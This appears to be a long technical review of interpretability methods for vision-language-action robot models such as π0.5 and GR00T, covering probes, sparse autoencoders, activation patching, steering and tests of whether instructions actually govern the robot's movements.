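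Probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't need an unembedding. A linear probe predicts a concept from a latent *h* as *w* · *h* + *b*, with the weights *w* and the constant *b* fitted to labelled examples. An SAE approximates each latent as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It needs no labels, but researchers have to name each direction afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate it. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, trained SAEs on the hidden layers of VLAs. Probes have the advantage that researchers choose the concept beforehand, so they can check the predictions against known labels.

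### Which assumptions fail on a VLA

The tools for language models rely on conveniences of one architecture, according to *The Hitchhiker’s Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models* (ICML 2026). The paper warns against assuming seven of these conveniences, in cautions labelled A1 to A7. The seven include a single residual stream, a single unembedding matrix, layers that are all alike, one forward pass per output, and a target token that researchers can verify. The paper also sorts VLAs into seven architecture types, each of which lacks between two and six of these conveniences.

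π0.5 has two residual streams, one in the backbone and one in the action expert. The expert's latents are half as wide, so nobody can multiply them by the backbone's unembedding, and the attempt produces an error. A researcher could get round this by training a map from the expert's latents to words, but that map would then be a captioner that may have learned to guess.

The expert has no unembedding. Its last step turns a latent into a velocity, and applying that step early gives an unfinished movement. A backbone's unembedding can also stop matching its latents. In π0, only the flow-matching error trains the backbone, so nothing keeps its latents aligned with the unembedding learned in pretraining. An unintelligible readout from that backbone therefore doesn't show that a concept is gone.

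Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, add that many of the concepts people care about in a robot concern the future. A single direction may be enough to read how high a cup is now. How high it will be in two seconds depends on the movement, so the direction has to depend on the movement too. They write the future quantity as

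*ψ*(*x* after *u*) = *λ*(*x*) · *γ*(*u*),

where *λ*(*x*) is the latent for the current state *x*, and *γ*(*u*) is a probe direction calculated from the candidate movement *u*. They prove that, under certain conditions on the physics, some latent of finite size makes this work to any desired accuracy. That is a theorem about what a latent could contain, so a trained VLA need not have such a latent. In their test on OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA that outputs continuous movements, linear probes of this kind did remain competitive with more flexible ones.

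Only some layers in GR00T N1.7's action module attend to the words of the instruction, so we can't assume its layers are alike. If a probe's accuracy changes between two layers, that may be due to a difference in what the layers attend to rather than a change in the concept itself.

A language model produces each token in one pass, but π0.5 runs its action expert ten times for each chunk of movement. Every position in each of the expert's layers therefore has ten latents, one for each denoising step, and a probe fitted to one step may fail on another.

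Activation patching requires no vocabulary, so it can be used on models that output actions. Wulff and Cangelosi used it inside the action modules of both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Its effect is harder to measure there than in a language model, where a researcher can check whether patching changed "Paris" to "Rome". A robot can reach a cup along many paths, and two runs on identical input differ because the action expert starts from random noise. An experimenter therefore has to use the same noise in both runs, or average over many runs, and decide beforehand how to measure a difference.

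Even before any robot training, a reading method can miss most of the interpretable content at the positions where a VLM processes an image. *LatentLens* (2026) reports that existing lenses typically gave interpretable readouts for 11–35% of image tokens in six VLMs. Its own method, which matches image tokens to similar latents produced by text, averaged 86% on one of these models and 78% on another. Someone who relied on the older lenses would have concluded that most of what these models represent about an image has no connection to words.

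The table below applies these points to the components from the audit.

| Component | Logit and Jacobian lenses | Probes | Patching and steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone still trained on text | Usable at word positions, weaker at image positions | Usable | Usable |
| Backbone trained only through an action expert | Unreliable; the unembedding may be out of date | Usable if refitted | Usable |
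| Backbone that outputs action tokens | Usable, but action tokens compete with words | Usable | Usable |
| Action expert | No vocabulary to read into | Usable for one layer and denoising step at a time | Usable with the noise held fixed |
| Latent world model trained without text | No vocabulary to read into | Usable with an untrained encoder as a control | Usable if a prediction or plan gives something to measure |

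### Words that remain in the weights

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, carried out the earliest test of whether a VLA still contains the vocabulary of its VLM. They looked at the feed-forward part of each transformer layer, which adds

FFN(*x*) = Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*) *w*ᵢ

to the residual stream. The activation *f*ᵢ(*x*) of neuron *i* depends on the input, but its value vector *w*ᵢ is fixed once training ends. Multiplying a value vector by the unembedding gives the list of tokens that the neuron promotes. This requires no robot data, which are expensive, while SAEs need a great deal of data.

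Häon and colleagues drew ten value vectors at random from each layer of PaliGemma and of the VLA built on it, which they call π0. They counted a vector as patterned if at least four of its top 30 tokens had something in common. They classed a patterned vector as non-semantic if a shallow rule explained the pattern, such as the same three opening letters, and as semantic otherwise. One vector in the VLA promoted "tough", "strength" and "strongest", and another promoted Spanish given names such as Javier and Jorge. The two models had similar rates of patterned vectors and of semantic vectors.

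Both models have 18 layers, so the comparison rests on 180 vectors from each and could easily miss a fall of up to about ten percentage points. The rule of four in 30 is lenient, but it applies equally to both models, so the result is better evidence that robot training changed little than it is of the share of neurons with a clear meaning.

Robot training did have a visible effect. Action tokens made up at least a few percent of the top 100 tokens in every layer, and their share was highest in the last layer. Häon and colleagues also compared π0-FAST, the version of π0 that outputs movements as tokens, with a copy trained further on the robot dataset DROID. Almost all the significant changes involved action tokens. Common words from the DROID instructions became about 1.2 times as frequent.

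If a value vector still maps to recognizable words after robot training, that is only weak evidence that the model uses those words' concepts. Value vectors are weights, so a neuron's list of tokens is the same whether the neuron is active often or never. A robot arm has no obvious use for the names Javier and Jorge, and the vector that maps to them may have survived simply because nothing in robot training pushed it to change. A vector that maps to "fragile" could survive in the same way.

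Häon and colleagues therefore also intervened on neurons whose value vectors promoted words such as "fast" or "slow", setting their activations to a constant while the robot was working. In simulation, they used OpenVLA on ten long LIBERO tasks, with ten runs per task. Activating the "fast" neurons moved the arm 27.7% further on average than activating the "slow" ones. The effect was uneven, with reported effect sizes ranging from −0.09 (practically nothing) to 1.42 (large). Activating "up" neurons from the later half of the layers raised the arm's displacement by 0.086, compared with only 0.007 for those from the earlier half.

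The researchers tested π0-FAST on a real arm after training it further on their own recordings. An operator had carried a toy penguin to a basket at three heights and a toy seal to a plate at three speeds. The instructions never mentioned height or speed. Activating six "low" neurons produced the lowest paths, and activating six "slow" neurons produced the slowest movements. The "high" and "fast" neurons made little difference compared with no intervention. Six random neurons also had little effect, so the meaning of the words evidently mattered. Adding "low" or "slow" to the instruction worked less well than activating the neurons. In the speed test, however, the arm always carried out the unmodified movement, and the researchers only compared what the altered models would have done next.

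These experiments show that the link between words and movements can be causal, but not that it is causal in normal operation, because forcing a neuron to a high constant may put the network in a state it never reaches by itself. To test normal operation, researchers could silence the "slow" neurons while a robot is moving slowly and see whether it speeds up. The experiments also provide no evidence about action experts, since OpenVLA and π0-FAST both output movements as tokens. Häon and colleagues also warn that a group of neurons can mix different behaviours, such as "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a vector aligned with "up" in one model or task may behave differently in another.

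### Straight lines through the latents

A researcher can avoid the vocabulary by fitting a probe to the behaviour of interest. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) did this for OpenVLA, π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*. Linear probes on the backbones recovered the position of the robot's hand with an *R*² of 0.81 to 1.00, where 1 means the probe explains all the variation. Probes for the next movement did much worse, especially on recordings from real robots.

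Most of these models receive measurements of the robot's own pose as input, so the high scores for position may only show that the probe can recover those measurements. OpenVLA receives a single camera image and no pose measurements, so its scores are more informative. The probes also used latents averaged over all token positions. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) found that, for SAEs, such averaging destroys information needed for the action, so a low score for movements may come from the averaging.

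Conclusions in this area are still changing. Buurmeijer and colleagues' ICML abstract reported that features relevant to action were hard to separate linearly in OpenVLA and easy to recover in π0.5. The September 2026 revision no longer makes this contrast. It reports usable linear information in both architectures, and a larger gap between simulated and real data than between the architectures.

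To steer a robot, they make the smallest change to the latent that brings the probe's reading to the desired value:

*u* = (target − reading) × *w* / ‖*w*‖².

They add *u* at every token position, and only when the probe's reading is outside the permitted range. This guarantees that the new reading is within the range, so only the robot's behaviour can be evidence that the steering worked.

Steering changed the robot's behaviour. An unmodified π0.5 picked up a mug of coffee by the handle in 14% of 50 runs and put a finger in the coffee in the rest. Steering raised handle use to 74%, compared with 46% for a more careful prompt and 38% for the method of Häon and colleagues. When the robot had to choose something to put in a blender, it took a banana instead of a metal fork in 52% of runs without steering and 100% with it.

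The experiment shows that the robot's choice depends on something linear in π0.5's backbone, which decoding alone could not establish. It does not show that π0.5 represents forks as dangerous in blenders. The researchers fitted the probes to earlier runs, labelled by what the robot had done, so the probes could have relied on any latent feature that differed between banana runs and fork runs, including one that only encodes where the hand is heading.

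Linear steering did much worse in *DiMaS* (Khayatan, Meziane and colleagues, 2026), which tested it on the speed and vertical movement of π0.5 and of SmolVLA, a smaller VLA that also has a flow-matching expert. Linear shifts often had no effect, or changed the robot's speed in the same direction whether they were meant to raise or lower it. Yet speed was easy to decode. In SmolVLA, a linear classifier separated latents for fast and slow movements with at most 87% accuracy in the backbone and nearly 100% in the expert's later denoising steps. Some of that accuracy is unsurprising, because the researchers calculated speed from the movement that the expert was about to output.

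A feature can be decodable without being steerable because adding a vector moves a cloud of points but doesn't change its shape. Suppose the latents for fast movements are at 10 and 14, and those for slow movements are at 0 and 1. The averages differ by 11.5, so the usual linear method subtracts 11.5 from the fast latents, which moves them to −1.5 and 2.5. Their average now matches that of the slow latents, but neither is where a slow latent would be. Khayatan and colleagues use optimal transport, which pairs points from the two clouds to minimize the total squared distance. In this example, it would move 10 to 0 and 14 to 1.

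In DiMaS, each new latent *h* is matched to the nearest stored example *P*(*h*), the transport map *T* gives that example's destination, and the latent moves part of the way there:

*h* → (1 − *α*) *h* + *α* *T*(*P*(*h*)).

Steering with *α* at 0.5 could make the robot move faster or slower with both models, mostly without making tasks fail. On longer tasks, slowing π0.5 down reduced the success rate from 96% to 90%. Vertical movement was harder to change without causing failures. An arm that stays low can't lift an object over the side of a basket, so some of these failures occurred because the steering worked as intended.

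The disagreement about linear steering is unresolved. Jeong and colleagues also found linear steering competitive, on a model without denoising steps, which suggests that the action expert is the difficult part. But Khayatan and colleagues had little success with linear shifts in the backbone either, using a method based on Buurmeijer and colleagues' method. The choice of feature may explain more of the disagreement. The backbone could determine early whether the robot takes a banana or a fork, while speed has to be right throughout the movement. A failed linear intervention is therefore poor evidence that a planner does not use a concept.

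A probe can help predict a robot's failures even if it can't steer the robot or explain its behavior. In *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yang and Mokalla used probes on π0.5's action expert to predict failed tasks. They found that the most useful signal was the confidence of a probe for the direction of movement.

### When the reader supplies the answer

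A language model trained to describe a frozen encoder's latents can write fluent and accurate sentences from its own knowledge, even if the latents contain little about the scene. Good descriptions therefore don't show which of the two networks supplied the content. *Probing the Latent World* (Liu, 2026) calls this the attribution problem. The same doubt applies to tools that put a model's wordless reasoning into text.

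Suppose the cup is on the table in 90 of 100 test scenes. A captioner that ignores the latents and always writes "the cup is on the table" is right 90% of the time. A score of 93% can therefore be misleading, because the captioner may have been right in only three of the ten scenes where the cup is somewhere else, and those are the scenes that test whether it reads the latents.

The most direct control is a text-only captioner trained on the same descriptions but without access to the latents. It should receive the same instruction as the full captioner, because "put the cup in the sink" already reveals that there is a cup and a sink. Only the full captioner's improvement over this baseline can count as reading the latents. Testers should also report this improvement separately for unusual scenes, which are the ones that matter for safety.

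Shuffled latents also test whether the captioner uses the latents. The tester keeps the instruction but swaps in latents from another scene, and the description should change to fit that scene. If it stays the same, it came from the instruction or from the captioner's training. With a probe, researchers can instead shuffle the labels before training to measure how high the probe can score by memorising its examples.

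An untrained encoder serves as a control for a different problem, that the concept may not be in the encoder's learned representation at all. Researchers give the encoder random weights, fit the same reader to its latents and compare the scores, because even a random network preserves much of the information in an image. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites a paper whose title states that automated interpretability metrics do not distinguish trained transformers from random ones. SAE features therefore need this control as much as probes do, even when their automatic descriptions are neat.

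Liu tries to avoid the attribution problem with a reader that uses no words. It assigns each latent from V-JEPA 2, a frozen video encoder, to the nearest of eight symbols learned without labels. The symbols' frequencies differed slightly between kinds of action. Liu argues that this structure must come from the encoder's training, since the reader contains no prior knowledge that could have produced it. But an encoder with random weights would also turn different videos into different latents, so the symbols' frequencies might differ between actions there too. Liu's baseline was random noise, which carries no information about the videos, so it can't show how much of the structure came from training.

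A reader could pass all these controls and still be a human simulator, reporting what a person would conclude from the picture. To check for this, testers need a scene in which the picture would mislead a person but the system has other information. Suppose a robot closes its gripper and misses the cup. From the camera's angle, the cup still seems to be between its fingers, but the joint measurements show that the fingers have closed completely. The robot's behaviour depends on those measurements if it opens its gripper and tries again, but goes ahead as usual when testers replace them with measurements from a successful grasp. In that case, a reader that reports "holding the cup" just before the second attempt is describing the picture rather than the information the robot is acting on.

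## Testing whether the instruction governs the action

A robot's latents can represent its instruction accurately even when the instruction hardly affects what the robot does. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Bryce Grant, Xijia Zhao and Peng Wang fitted linear probes to the late layers of five VLAs, and the probes distinguished different kinds of prompt with over 99% accuracy. But when the researchers put "do not" in front of π0.5's usual instructions, the simulated robot completed the forbidden task in 29 of 30 episodes.

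Testing whether an instruction governs the action requires an intervention. Researchers can remove or replace the instruction while keeping the scene the same, which is called counterfactual prompting, or copy latents from one run into another. Grant and colleagues used both methods on six models, in more than 420,000 episodes, nearly all simulated. Five of the models take instructions: π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA, GR00T N1.5 (an earlier version of N1.7) and X-VLA, a small VLA for many types of robot. The sixth, ACT, has no language input and served as a control.

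### Removing the instruction

The table gives success rates on three sets of LIBERO tasks, first with the correct prompt and then with an empty one.

| Model | LIBERO-Object | LIBERO-Spatial | LIBERO-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% → 96% | 92% → 58% | 98% → 12% |
| X-VLA | 100% → 60% | 98% → 48% | 94% → 10% |
| π0.5 | 91% → 32% | 91% → 55% | 93% → 6% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93% → 70% | not reported | 97% → 0% |
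| SmolVLA | 89% → 0% | not reported | not reported |

In LIBERO-Object, the objects on the table differ from task to task, so a robot that has learned the training scenes can often work out the task from the picture. In LIBERO-Goal, all ten tasks share one scene, so the picture gives practically no information about which task to do. Without the instruction, X-VLA and OpenVLA-OFT succeeded about 10% of the time in LIBERO-Goal, roughly the rate a robot would achieve by always carrying out the same task.

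When the scene alone reveals the task, training doesn't require a robot to use its instruction. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a VLA trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of attempts on 24 tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, compared with 47.8% for a model that had instructions.

Failure with an empty prompt is harder to interpret than success, because an empty prompt is also an unusual input. SmolVLA failed in all 500 LIBERO-Object episodes without an instruction, and in all 12 episodes with a single-token, empty or irrelevant prompt. Yet *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that SmolVLA goes to the same place on LIBERO-Object when the instruction names a different object. SmolVLA apparently needs a normal-looking instruction to work at all, while the content of that instruction has little influence on where it reaches.

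In an earlier abstract, *Not All Features Are Created Equal* stated that "vision completely dominates language" and that π0.5 and the other models did as well with empty prompts as with correct ones. The November 2026 revision contradicts this, as the table shows. On LIBERO-10, a set of longer tasks, π0.5's success fell from 86% to 57%. Two other figures for π0.5, 0% and 77%, come from different tests and don't conflict. The 0% is for LIBERO-Goal with another task's prompt, and the 77% is for an empty prompt with latents copied in from a normal run. The newer numbers are more trustworthy, though the 500 episodes behind each one started from only one layout per task.

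### Replacing the instruction

An empty prompt is an unusual input, so another test is to give the model a different instruction in the same scene. According to *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026), VLAs then tend to carry out the task they learned in that scene, and the arm moves toward objects from that task even when the new instruction concerns something else.

Zhang and colleagues found that the instruction governs the action in only some models. Suppose a robot learned to pick up soup from spot A in one scene and butter from spot B in another. The soup scene also contains butter, at spot C. An experimenter asks for the butter in the soup scene and records where the gripper first closes. A robot that repeats what it learned in that scene goes to A. A robot that links the word "butter" to a remembered place goes to B, and one that finds the named object in the picture goes to C.

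In tests of this kind, OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and TurboVLA went to A. π0 and π0-FAST went to B, and so did π0.5 in most episodes. The instruction therefore governs where the last three models reach, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that vision dominates. But it sends them to a place they learned in training, so a test that only checked whether the robot responded to the new words would have overstated how well they follow instructions.

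*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes an extreme case. The robot was told to choose one of two objects, identified by position (top or bottom) or by colour (red or blue), in layouts that broke the usual pairing of colours with positions. GR00T N1.6 chose correctly 100% of the time when the instruction gave the position and 5% of the time when it gave the colour. Guessing would score 50%, so the colour word clearly had an effect. The word "red" made the robot move down wherever the red object was.

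Grant and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about π0.5, that it doesn't use an object's name to decide where to go. When they changed the name, the hand's final position did not differ significantly. This test was unlikely to find a difference on LIBERO-Object, because every task ends with an object in the basket, whichever object the robot picked up. Zhang and colleagues' measure, the first closing of the gripper, suits the question much better. But the final position also did not differ on LIBERO-Goal, where the basket can't explain the result.

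#### Two routes for one instruction

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the cause of π0.5's habit. They switched the positions of the requested object and another object and left the instruction unchanged. At the tokens for the object's name, the backbone's attention followed the object to its new position, so the model had evidently located it, but the arm still usually went to the old position.

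In π0.5, the instruction can reach the action expert in two ways. The expert can attend directly to the instruction's positions, or it can attend to latents at image positions, which themselves attend to the instruction. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route separately over 200 episodes. The unmodified robot reached the moved object in 29 episodes, by a strict count that excluded cases where the arm might have been returning to another remembered place. It never reached the object when the image route was blocked, but did so in 64 episodes when the direct route was blocked. The instruction was therefore pulling the arm towards the object through the image route and towards the object's old location through the direct route.

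They also turned this diagnosis into a correction. Let *v* be the velocity that the action expert predicts at a denoising step. The contribution of each route is the change in *v* when that route is blocked:

*v*(image) = *v* − *v*[image route blocked]

*v*(direct) = *v* − *v*[direct route blocked].

At every step, the robot uses *v* + *a* · *v*(image) − *b* · *v*(direct), where *a* sets how much to amplify the image route and *b* how much to suppress the direct one. They set *b* to 1, which removes the direct contribution. On a test with moved objects, the robot reached the right object in 52.6% of episodes, up from 22.0%, and finished the task in 40.8%, up from 16.6%. This is strong evidence that the backbone's information about the object's location can control the arm, though it usually didn't in the unmodified model.

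Ordinary evaluation would not have revealed this, because both routes led to the same spot when the objects were in their usual places. In that arrangement, π0.5 reached the right object in 199 of 200 episodes even with the direct route blocked.

### Copying latents between runs

The early claim that vision dominates was based partly on activation patching. Grant and colleagues recorded latents from π0.5's backbone during runs with the correct prompt, then inserted them into runs with an empty prompt. The movements became almost identical to the normal ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.999. In the early abstract, they called the inserted latents visual and took the result to mean that the robot did not need language.

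But the latents came from runs with the correct prompt, so they may have contained the instruction. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) notes that attention in π0.5's backbone runs in both directions, so the latent at an image position can contain information from the prompt's words. Zhang and colleagues cite a direct demonstration by Swann and colleagues, who copied only the latents at image positions from a run with another instruction and found that the arm could switch to the target named in that instruction.

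Grant and colleagues' newer results support the same conclusion. On LIBERO-Goal, inserting the recorded latents recovered 88% of the success that π0.5 had lost with the empty prompt. The scene looks the same at the start of an episode for all ten goals, so purely visual latents could not have identified the right one. The researchers also edited the backbone only at the positions of the missing instruction. In GR00T, an edit at one early layer restored the right task in 94 of 100 episodes, compared with 5 for a random edit of the same size. Such edits worked in four of the five models, all except OpenVLA-OFT. However, the edits restored a goal where there was none, and nobody tested whether they could override a competing instruction.

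The current version keeps only a more modest claim, that four of the five models give language less weight than vision when the scene alone identifies the goal. A cleaner test of the original claim would record the donor latents under an empty prompt. Another option is to use MolmoBot or MolmoAct2, two VLAs in which image positions can't attend to the instruction that follows them.

#### Replayed movements

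In a second experiment, Grant and colleagues recorded latents from π0.5's action expert during one task and inserted them while the robot faced a different task's scene. In 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, the movement resembled the recorded task more than the one in the prompt. They conclude that the expert holds motor programs tied to fixed coordinates in the workspace.

The researchers repeated this on a real arm. Inserting the latents made the arm perform the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other, while random vectors of the same size did so in 1 of 48 trials. When the researchers moved the object by 10–15 cm, the arm still went to the recorded coordinates in all 50 trials and closed on empty air, or on the wrong block if one was there.

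The random vectors show that the content of the latents matters. The rest of the conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the researchers overwrote the last two of the expert's 18 layers, which leaves almost no computation in which the current scene could affect the movement. In simulation, when they also reused the original noise, the output matched the recorded movement exactly. An arm replaying a recording will miss an object that has moved. On the real arm, the same policy reached the moved object when the researchers inserted nothing. Tests on unmodified models, such as Zhang and colleagues' swaps, are better evidence that π0.5 memorises places.

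The result also varies more across models than one would think from the headline figures. For X-VLA, the recorded task won in 99.8% of cases excluding ambiguous ones, but in 52.8% including them.

### Goals in one pathway, movements in the other

Grant and colleagues propose that a VLA's VLM backbone selects the goal and its action expert generates the movement. If so, an auditor should read the backbone to learn what the robot is trying to do and the action expert to learn where the arm will go.

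The best evidence comes from SmolVLA, where latents inserted into the expert sent the arm to the wrong place, while latents inserted into the VLM mostly made it stall until time ran out. Probes on the expert recovered 58% of the information about the robot's physical state that an ideal probe could recover, compared with 13% for the VLM. In π0.5, the goal was somewhat easier to decode from the backbone (76% accuracy) than from the expert (63%). In GR00T, disabling any layer of the action module reduced success to zero, while disabling layers that process vision and language reduced it less.

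These are three different measurements on three models, and no model has yet shown the full pattern. The pathways in π0.5 also aren't cleanly separated, since its direct route carries the instruction into the expert, where it affects the arm's destination.

SAEs on the expert need particular care. Grant and colleagues replaced the expert's latents in π0.5 with an SAE's reconstruction. Success fell from 90% to 81% when the SAE reconstructed each of the 50 action positions separately, and to 3% when it worked from their average. The positions stand for successive moments of a movement, so averaging gives every moment the same latent. Some of this damage comes from overwriting the latents. When the researchers kept the original latents and added only the SAE's edit, success with an averaged SAE on X-VLA rose from 3% to 100% in one matched test. They did not try this on π0.5.

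### Which words change the movement

Wulff and Cangelosi tested the effect of individual words on π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 by making five kinds of change to LIBERO-10 instructions. The table shows each kind of change applied to the instruction "put the mug on the left plate", for a robot with a mug and two plates in front of it.

| Change | New instruction | What a robot that follows it should do |
|---|---|---|
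| Synonym | put the cup on the left plate | The same as before |
| More general word | put the drinking vessel on the left plate | The same as before |
| Opposite direction | put the mug on the right plate | Pick up the mug, go to the other plate |
| Absent object | put the kayak on the left plate | Leave the mug alone |
| Empty prompt | (nothing) | No defined answer |

For each change, Wulff and Cangelosi ran the model on the original and the altered instruction with the same images, 10,000 sampled moments in all. They then repeated the altered run with the original latent restored at one layer of the action module. Let *M* be the flow-matching error, which measures how far the predicted movement is from the demonstrated one. The effect of a layer is

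*M*(altered run, original latent restored) − *M*(altered run).

It is negative if restoring the latent brings the movement back towards the demonstration. Measuring this directly takes a separate run for every layer, so they mostly used an approximation called attribution patching. This method predicts the effect without making the replacement, by multiplying the difference between the original and altered latents by the gradient of *M*.

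Directional words had the largest effects in the early layers of both models. Naming an absent object had little effect. In GR00T, it made about as much difference as using a synonym, although a robot that understood the instruction should treat "cup" and "kayak" very differently.

Error is always measured against the original demonstration, so a robot that correctly goes to the plate named in the altered instruction will have a large error, and so will one that gets confused. The strong effect of directional words is therefore compatible with understanding but doesn't establish it. The weak effect of absent objects counts more against understanding, because the predicted movement stayed close to a demonstration that the instruction no longer described. Wulff and Cangelosi did not let the models act on the altered instructions, so we can't tell how often the robot would have picked up the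 mug.

They also measured how much the latents changed, using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how a set of samples is arranged in two groups of latents. A high score means the overall arrangement has stayed the same. In GR00T, directional words had some of the largest effects on the movement but hardly changed the arrangement. An auditor who looked only for large changes in the latents would have missed some of the most influential words.

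The results for π0.5 are less reliable. Attribution patching agreed closely with the exact method in GR00T, with a correlation of 0.95, but the correlation in π0.5 was only 0.09. For directional words at four layers of π0.5, attribution patching gave an effect near zero or slightly positive, while the exact method gave a strongly negative one. One would expect a negative effect if those layers carried the direction. Auditors should therefore use the exact method on π0.5, even though it takes more computation.

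### One episode from start to finish

An auditor can combine these methods to test whether "left" and "mug" govern the robot's movement. She first runs the original instruction, and the robot puts the mug down 20 cm to the left of the table's centre. She then changes "left" to "right" and keeps everything else the same, including the expert's starting noise. The robot now puts the mug down 20 cm to the right, so the direction word affects the movement in the correct way.

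Next she looks for the latents responsible. She reruns the episode with "left", but at a few layers she copies in the latents from the "right" run, and the mug ends up 10 cm to the right. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* scores such a result with

*E* = ⟨τ(patched) − τ(original), τ(reference) − τ(original)⟩ / ‖τ(reference) − τ(original)‖²,

where each τ lists the positions along a path, and the reference is the path for the other instruction. Using only the final positions, *E* is (10 + 20) × (20 + 20) / (20 + 20)², or 0.75. The patch moved the result three quarters of the way. As controls, she copies latents from a run with a synonym and adds a random vector of the same size, both of which should give an *E* near zero.

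The same paper indicates where to start in π0.5. The expert takes most of the relevant information from a narrow band of the backbone's layers, and patching three adjacent layers gave an *E* of over 0.7. A real robot whose expert could attend only to layers 14–16 succeeded in 67 of 100 trials, compared with 64 for the original. Early and middle layers at the noun's position determine which object the robot selects. The object's location appears in later layers, at other text positions and, in π0.5, at image positions.

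Finally, she swaps the mug with a bowl and repeats the original instruction. The gripper closes on the bowl, which is now where the mug was. In this scene, "left" passes the test and "mug" fails, even if a probe can read both words perfectly, so each concept has to be tested separately.

### When the stated goal is not the goal pursued

For the models in these experiments, it would be safer to assume that an instruction helps to select one of the behaviours they learned from demonstrations. People naturally assume instead that a robot given an instruction has that goal. In familiar scenes the two assumptions predict the same movements, so a high success rate there is no reason to prefer the second.

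The difference matters most for prohibitions. The demonstrations show a robot doing things, and "do not pick up the knife" differs from "pick up the knife" by only two words. Grant and colleagues' 30 episodes are a small sample from one model in simulation, but they give no reason to rely on a written prohibition as a safeguard. Until someone has tested the particular model, limits on what the robot may touch should be enforced outside the VLA.

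Reading the goal from the backbone doesn't remove the problem. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, someone reading π0.5's attention would have correctly concluded that the model had found the moved object, even as the arm headed elsewhere. A reading supports a claim about the goal pursued only if it predicts the movement in scenes where the named object has moved or the instruction asks for something unusual.

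Most of these results come from models fine-tuned on LIBERO, which has short instructions and few layouts. The π0.5 model on the real arm, trained on 335 demonstrations of seven tasks, did follow an object to its new position. Models with more varied training may well do better, but this needs to be tested with the same swaps.

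## Measuring what robot training does to linguistic structure

When a robot ignores the name of an object, robot training may have removed the concept from its latents, or it may have left the concept there but weakened its connection to the robot's movements. The concept is still readable only in the second case. Distinguishing the two cases requires repeating the same measurement at several points in training, which few researchers have done. The survey *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) finds only thin evidence on whether web knowledge survives action training.

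### One measurement at seven checkpoints

The most direct evidence comes from *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations*, by Xu, Shi and colleagues. They saved π0's weights before its 30,000 steps of training on LIBERO and after every 5,000 steps. At each of the seven checkpoints, they measured how well the model's action latents matched its instructions.

They take the latents at the action positions in layer 10 of 18 and average them into one vector *h*. A separate text encoder, Qwen3-VL-Embedding, turns the instruction into a vector *e*. π0's own language pathway changes during training, so it could not serve as a fixed reference. Two small networks, *A* and *B*, then project *h* and *e* into a shared space of 512 dimensions. Only *A* and *B* learn at this stage. For episode *n*, they minimise

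−log [ exp(sim(*A*(*h*ₙ), *B*(*e*ₙ)) / τ) / Σₘ exp(sim(*A*(*h*ₙ), *B*(*e*ₘ)) / τ) ],

where sim is cosine similarity, *m* runs over the instructions in the batch, and τ sets how heavily near misses count. The loss is low when the latent lies closer to its own instruction than to the others. A second term does the same in the opposite direction, from instructions to latents.

The score is the share of cases in which the right match ranks first, on tasks not used to fit *A* and *B*. Each of LIBERO's four sets supplies eight tasks for fitting and two for testing. Memorising which latents go with which sentence therefore doesn't help. The projection has to capture something that carries over to new tasks, such as what the latents for two different bowl tasks have in common.

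At the start of training, the right match ranked first in 62.74% of cases. This share dropped sharply early on, partly recovered, and fell again towards the end. Success on LIBERO-Pro, a version of the benchmark with changed objects, layouts and wording, rose and fell with it, while success on familiar tasks kept rising.

Xu and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.943 between the match and success on LIBERO-Pro. This statistic compares two rankings:

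*ρ* = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a checkpoint's two ranks and *n* is the number of checkpoints. There are only six, because the starting model had no trained LIBERO policy to test. With *n* = 6, a value of 0.943 means that the two rankings are identical except for one swap between neighbours.

Random orderings would agree this closely less than 1% of the time, but checkpoints from one training run are not independent. Each is a slightly altered version of the one before, so any two quantities that rise and then fall during the run will correlate strongly. Overfitting to the demonstrations could cause both declines without either causing the other. Xu and colleagues also found that, at the last checkpoint, the latents matched the instruction better in successful episodes than in failed ones. The cause could run the other way here, because a failing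 arm ends up in unusual positions, which would also change the latents.

The size of the score is also hard to interpret. Guessing gives 50% if the candidates are only the two held-out tasks of one set, and 12.5% if they are all eight. The decline is real in either case, but 62.74% could be a modest match or a good one.

#### What the starting model had already learned

Xu and colleagues call the first checkpoint both the "pretrained VLA" and the "pretrained backbone", which would be very different starting points. Their latents have 1,024 numbers each, the width of π0's action expert and half the width of its backbone. The expert starts with random weights, so if its latents already match instructions for unseen tasks, it has very probably had robot training.

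The curve therefore shows what fine-tuning on a small dataset did to a model that had already learned to control robots, not how much was lost when the VLM became a VLA. It also gives some support to the hopeful hypothesis. The audit predicted weak grounding in action experts because their training targets contain no words, but a new reader could often pick out the right instruction from the latents this expert had learned.

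#### What averaging can hide

On LIBERO, π0 produces 50 movements at a time, so *h* is an average over 50 positions. Grant and colleagues found that such averaging destroys information needed for the action. It should do less harm here, because the same instruction applies to all 50 positions.

Averaging over positions could still make a concept seem to fade when it has only become concentrated in fewer positions. Suppose that "bowl" is equally strong at all fifty positions before fine-tuning, and afterwards appears only at the five where the gripper closes. Its contribution to the average falls to a tenth, although it is as strong as before at those five positions. Plotting a separate curve for each position would distinguish concentration from fading. Xu and colleagues use an average with learned weights in their own training method.

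#### Old readers and new readers

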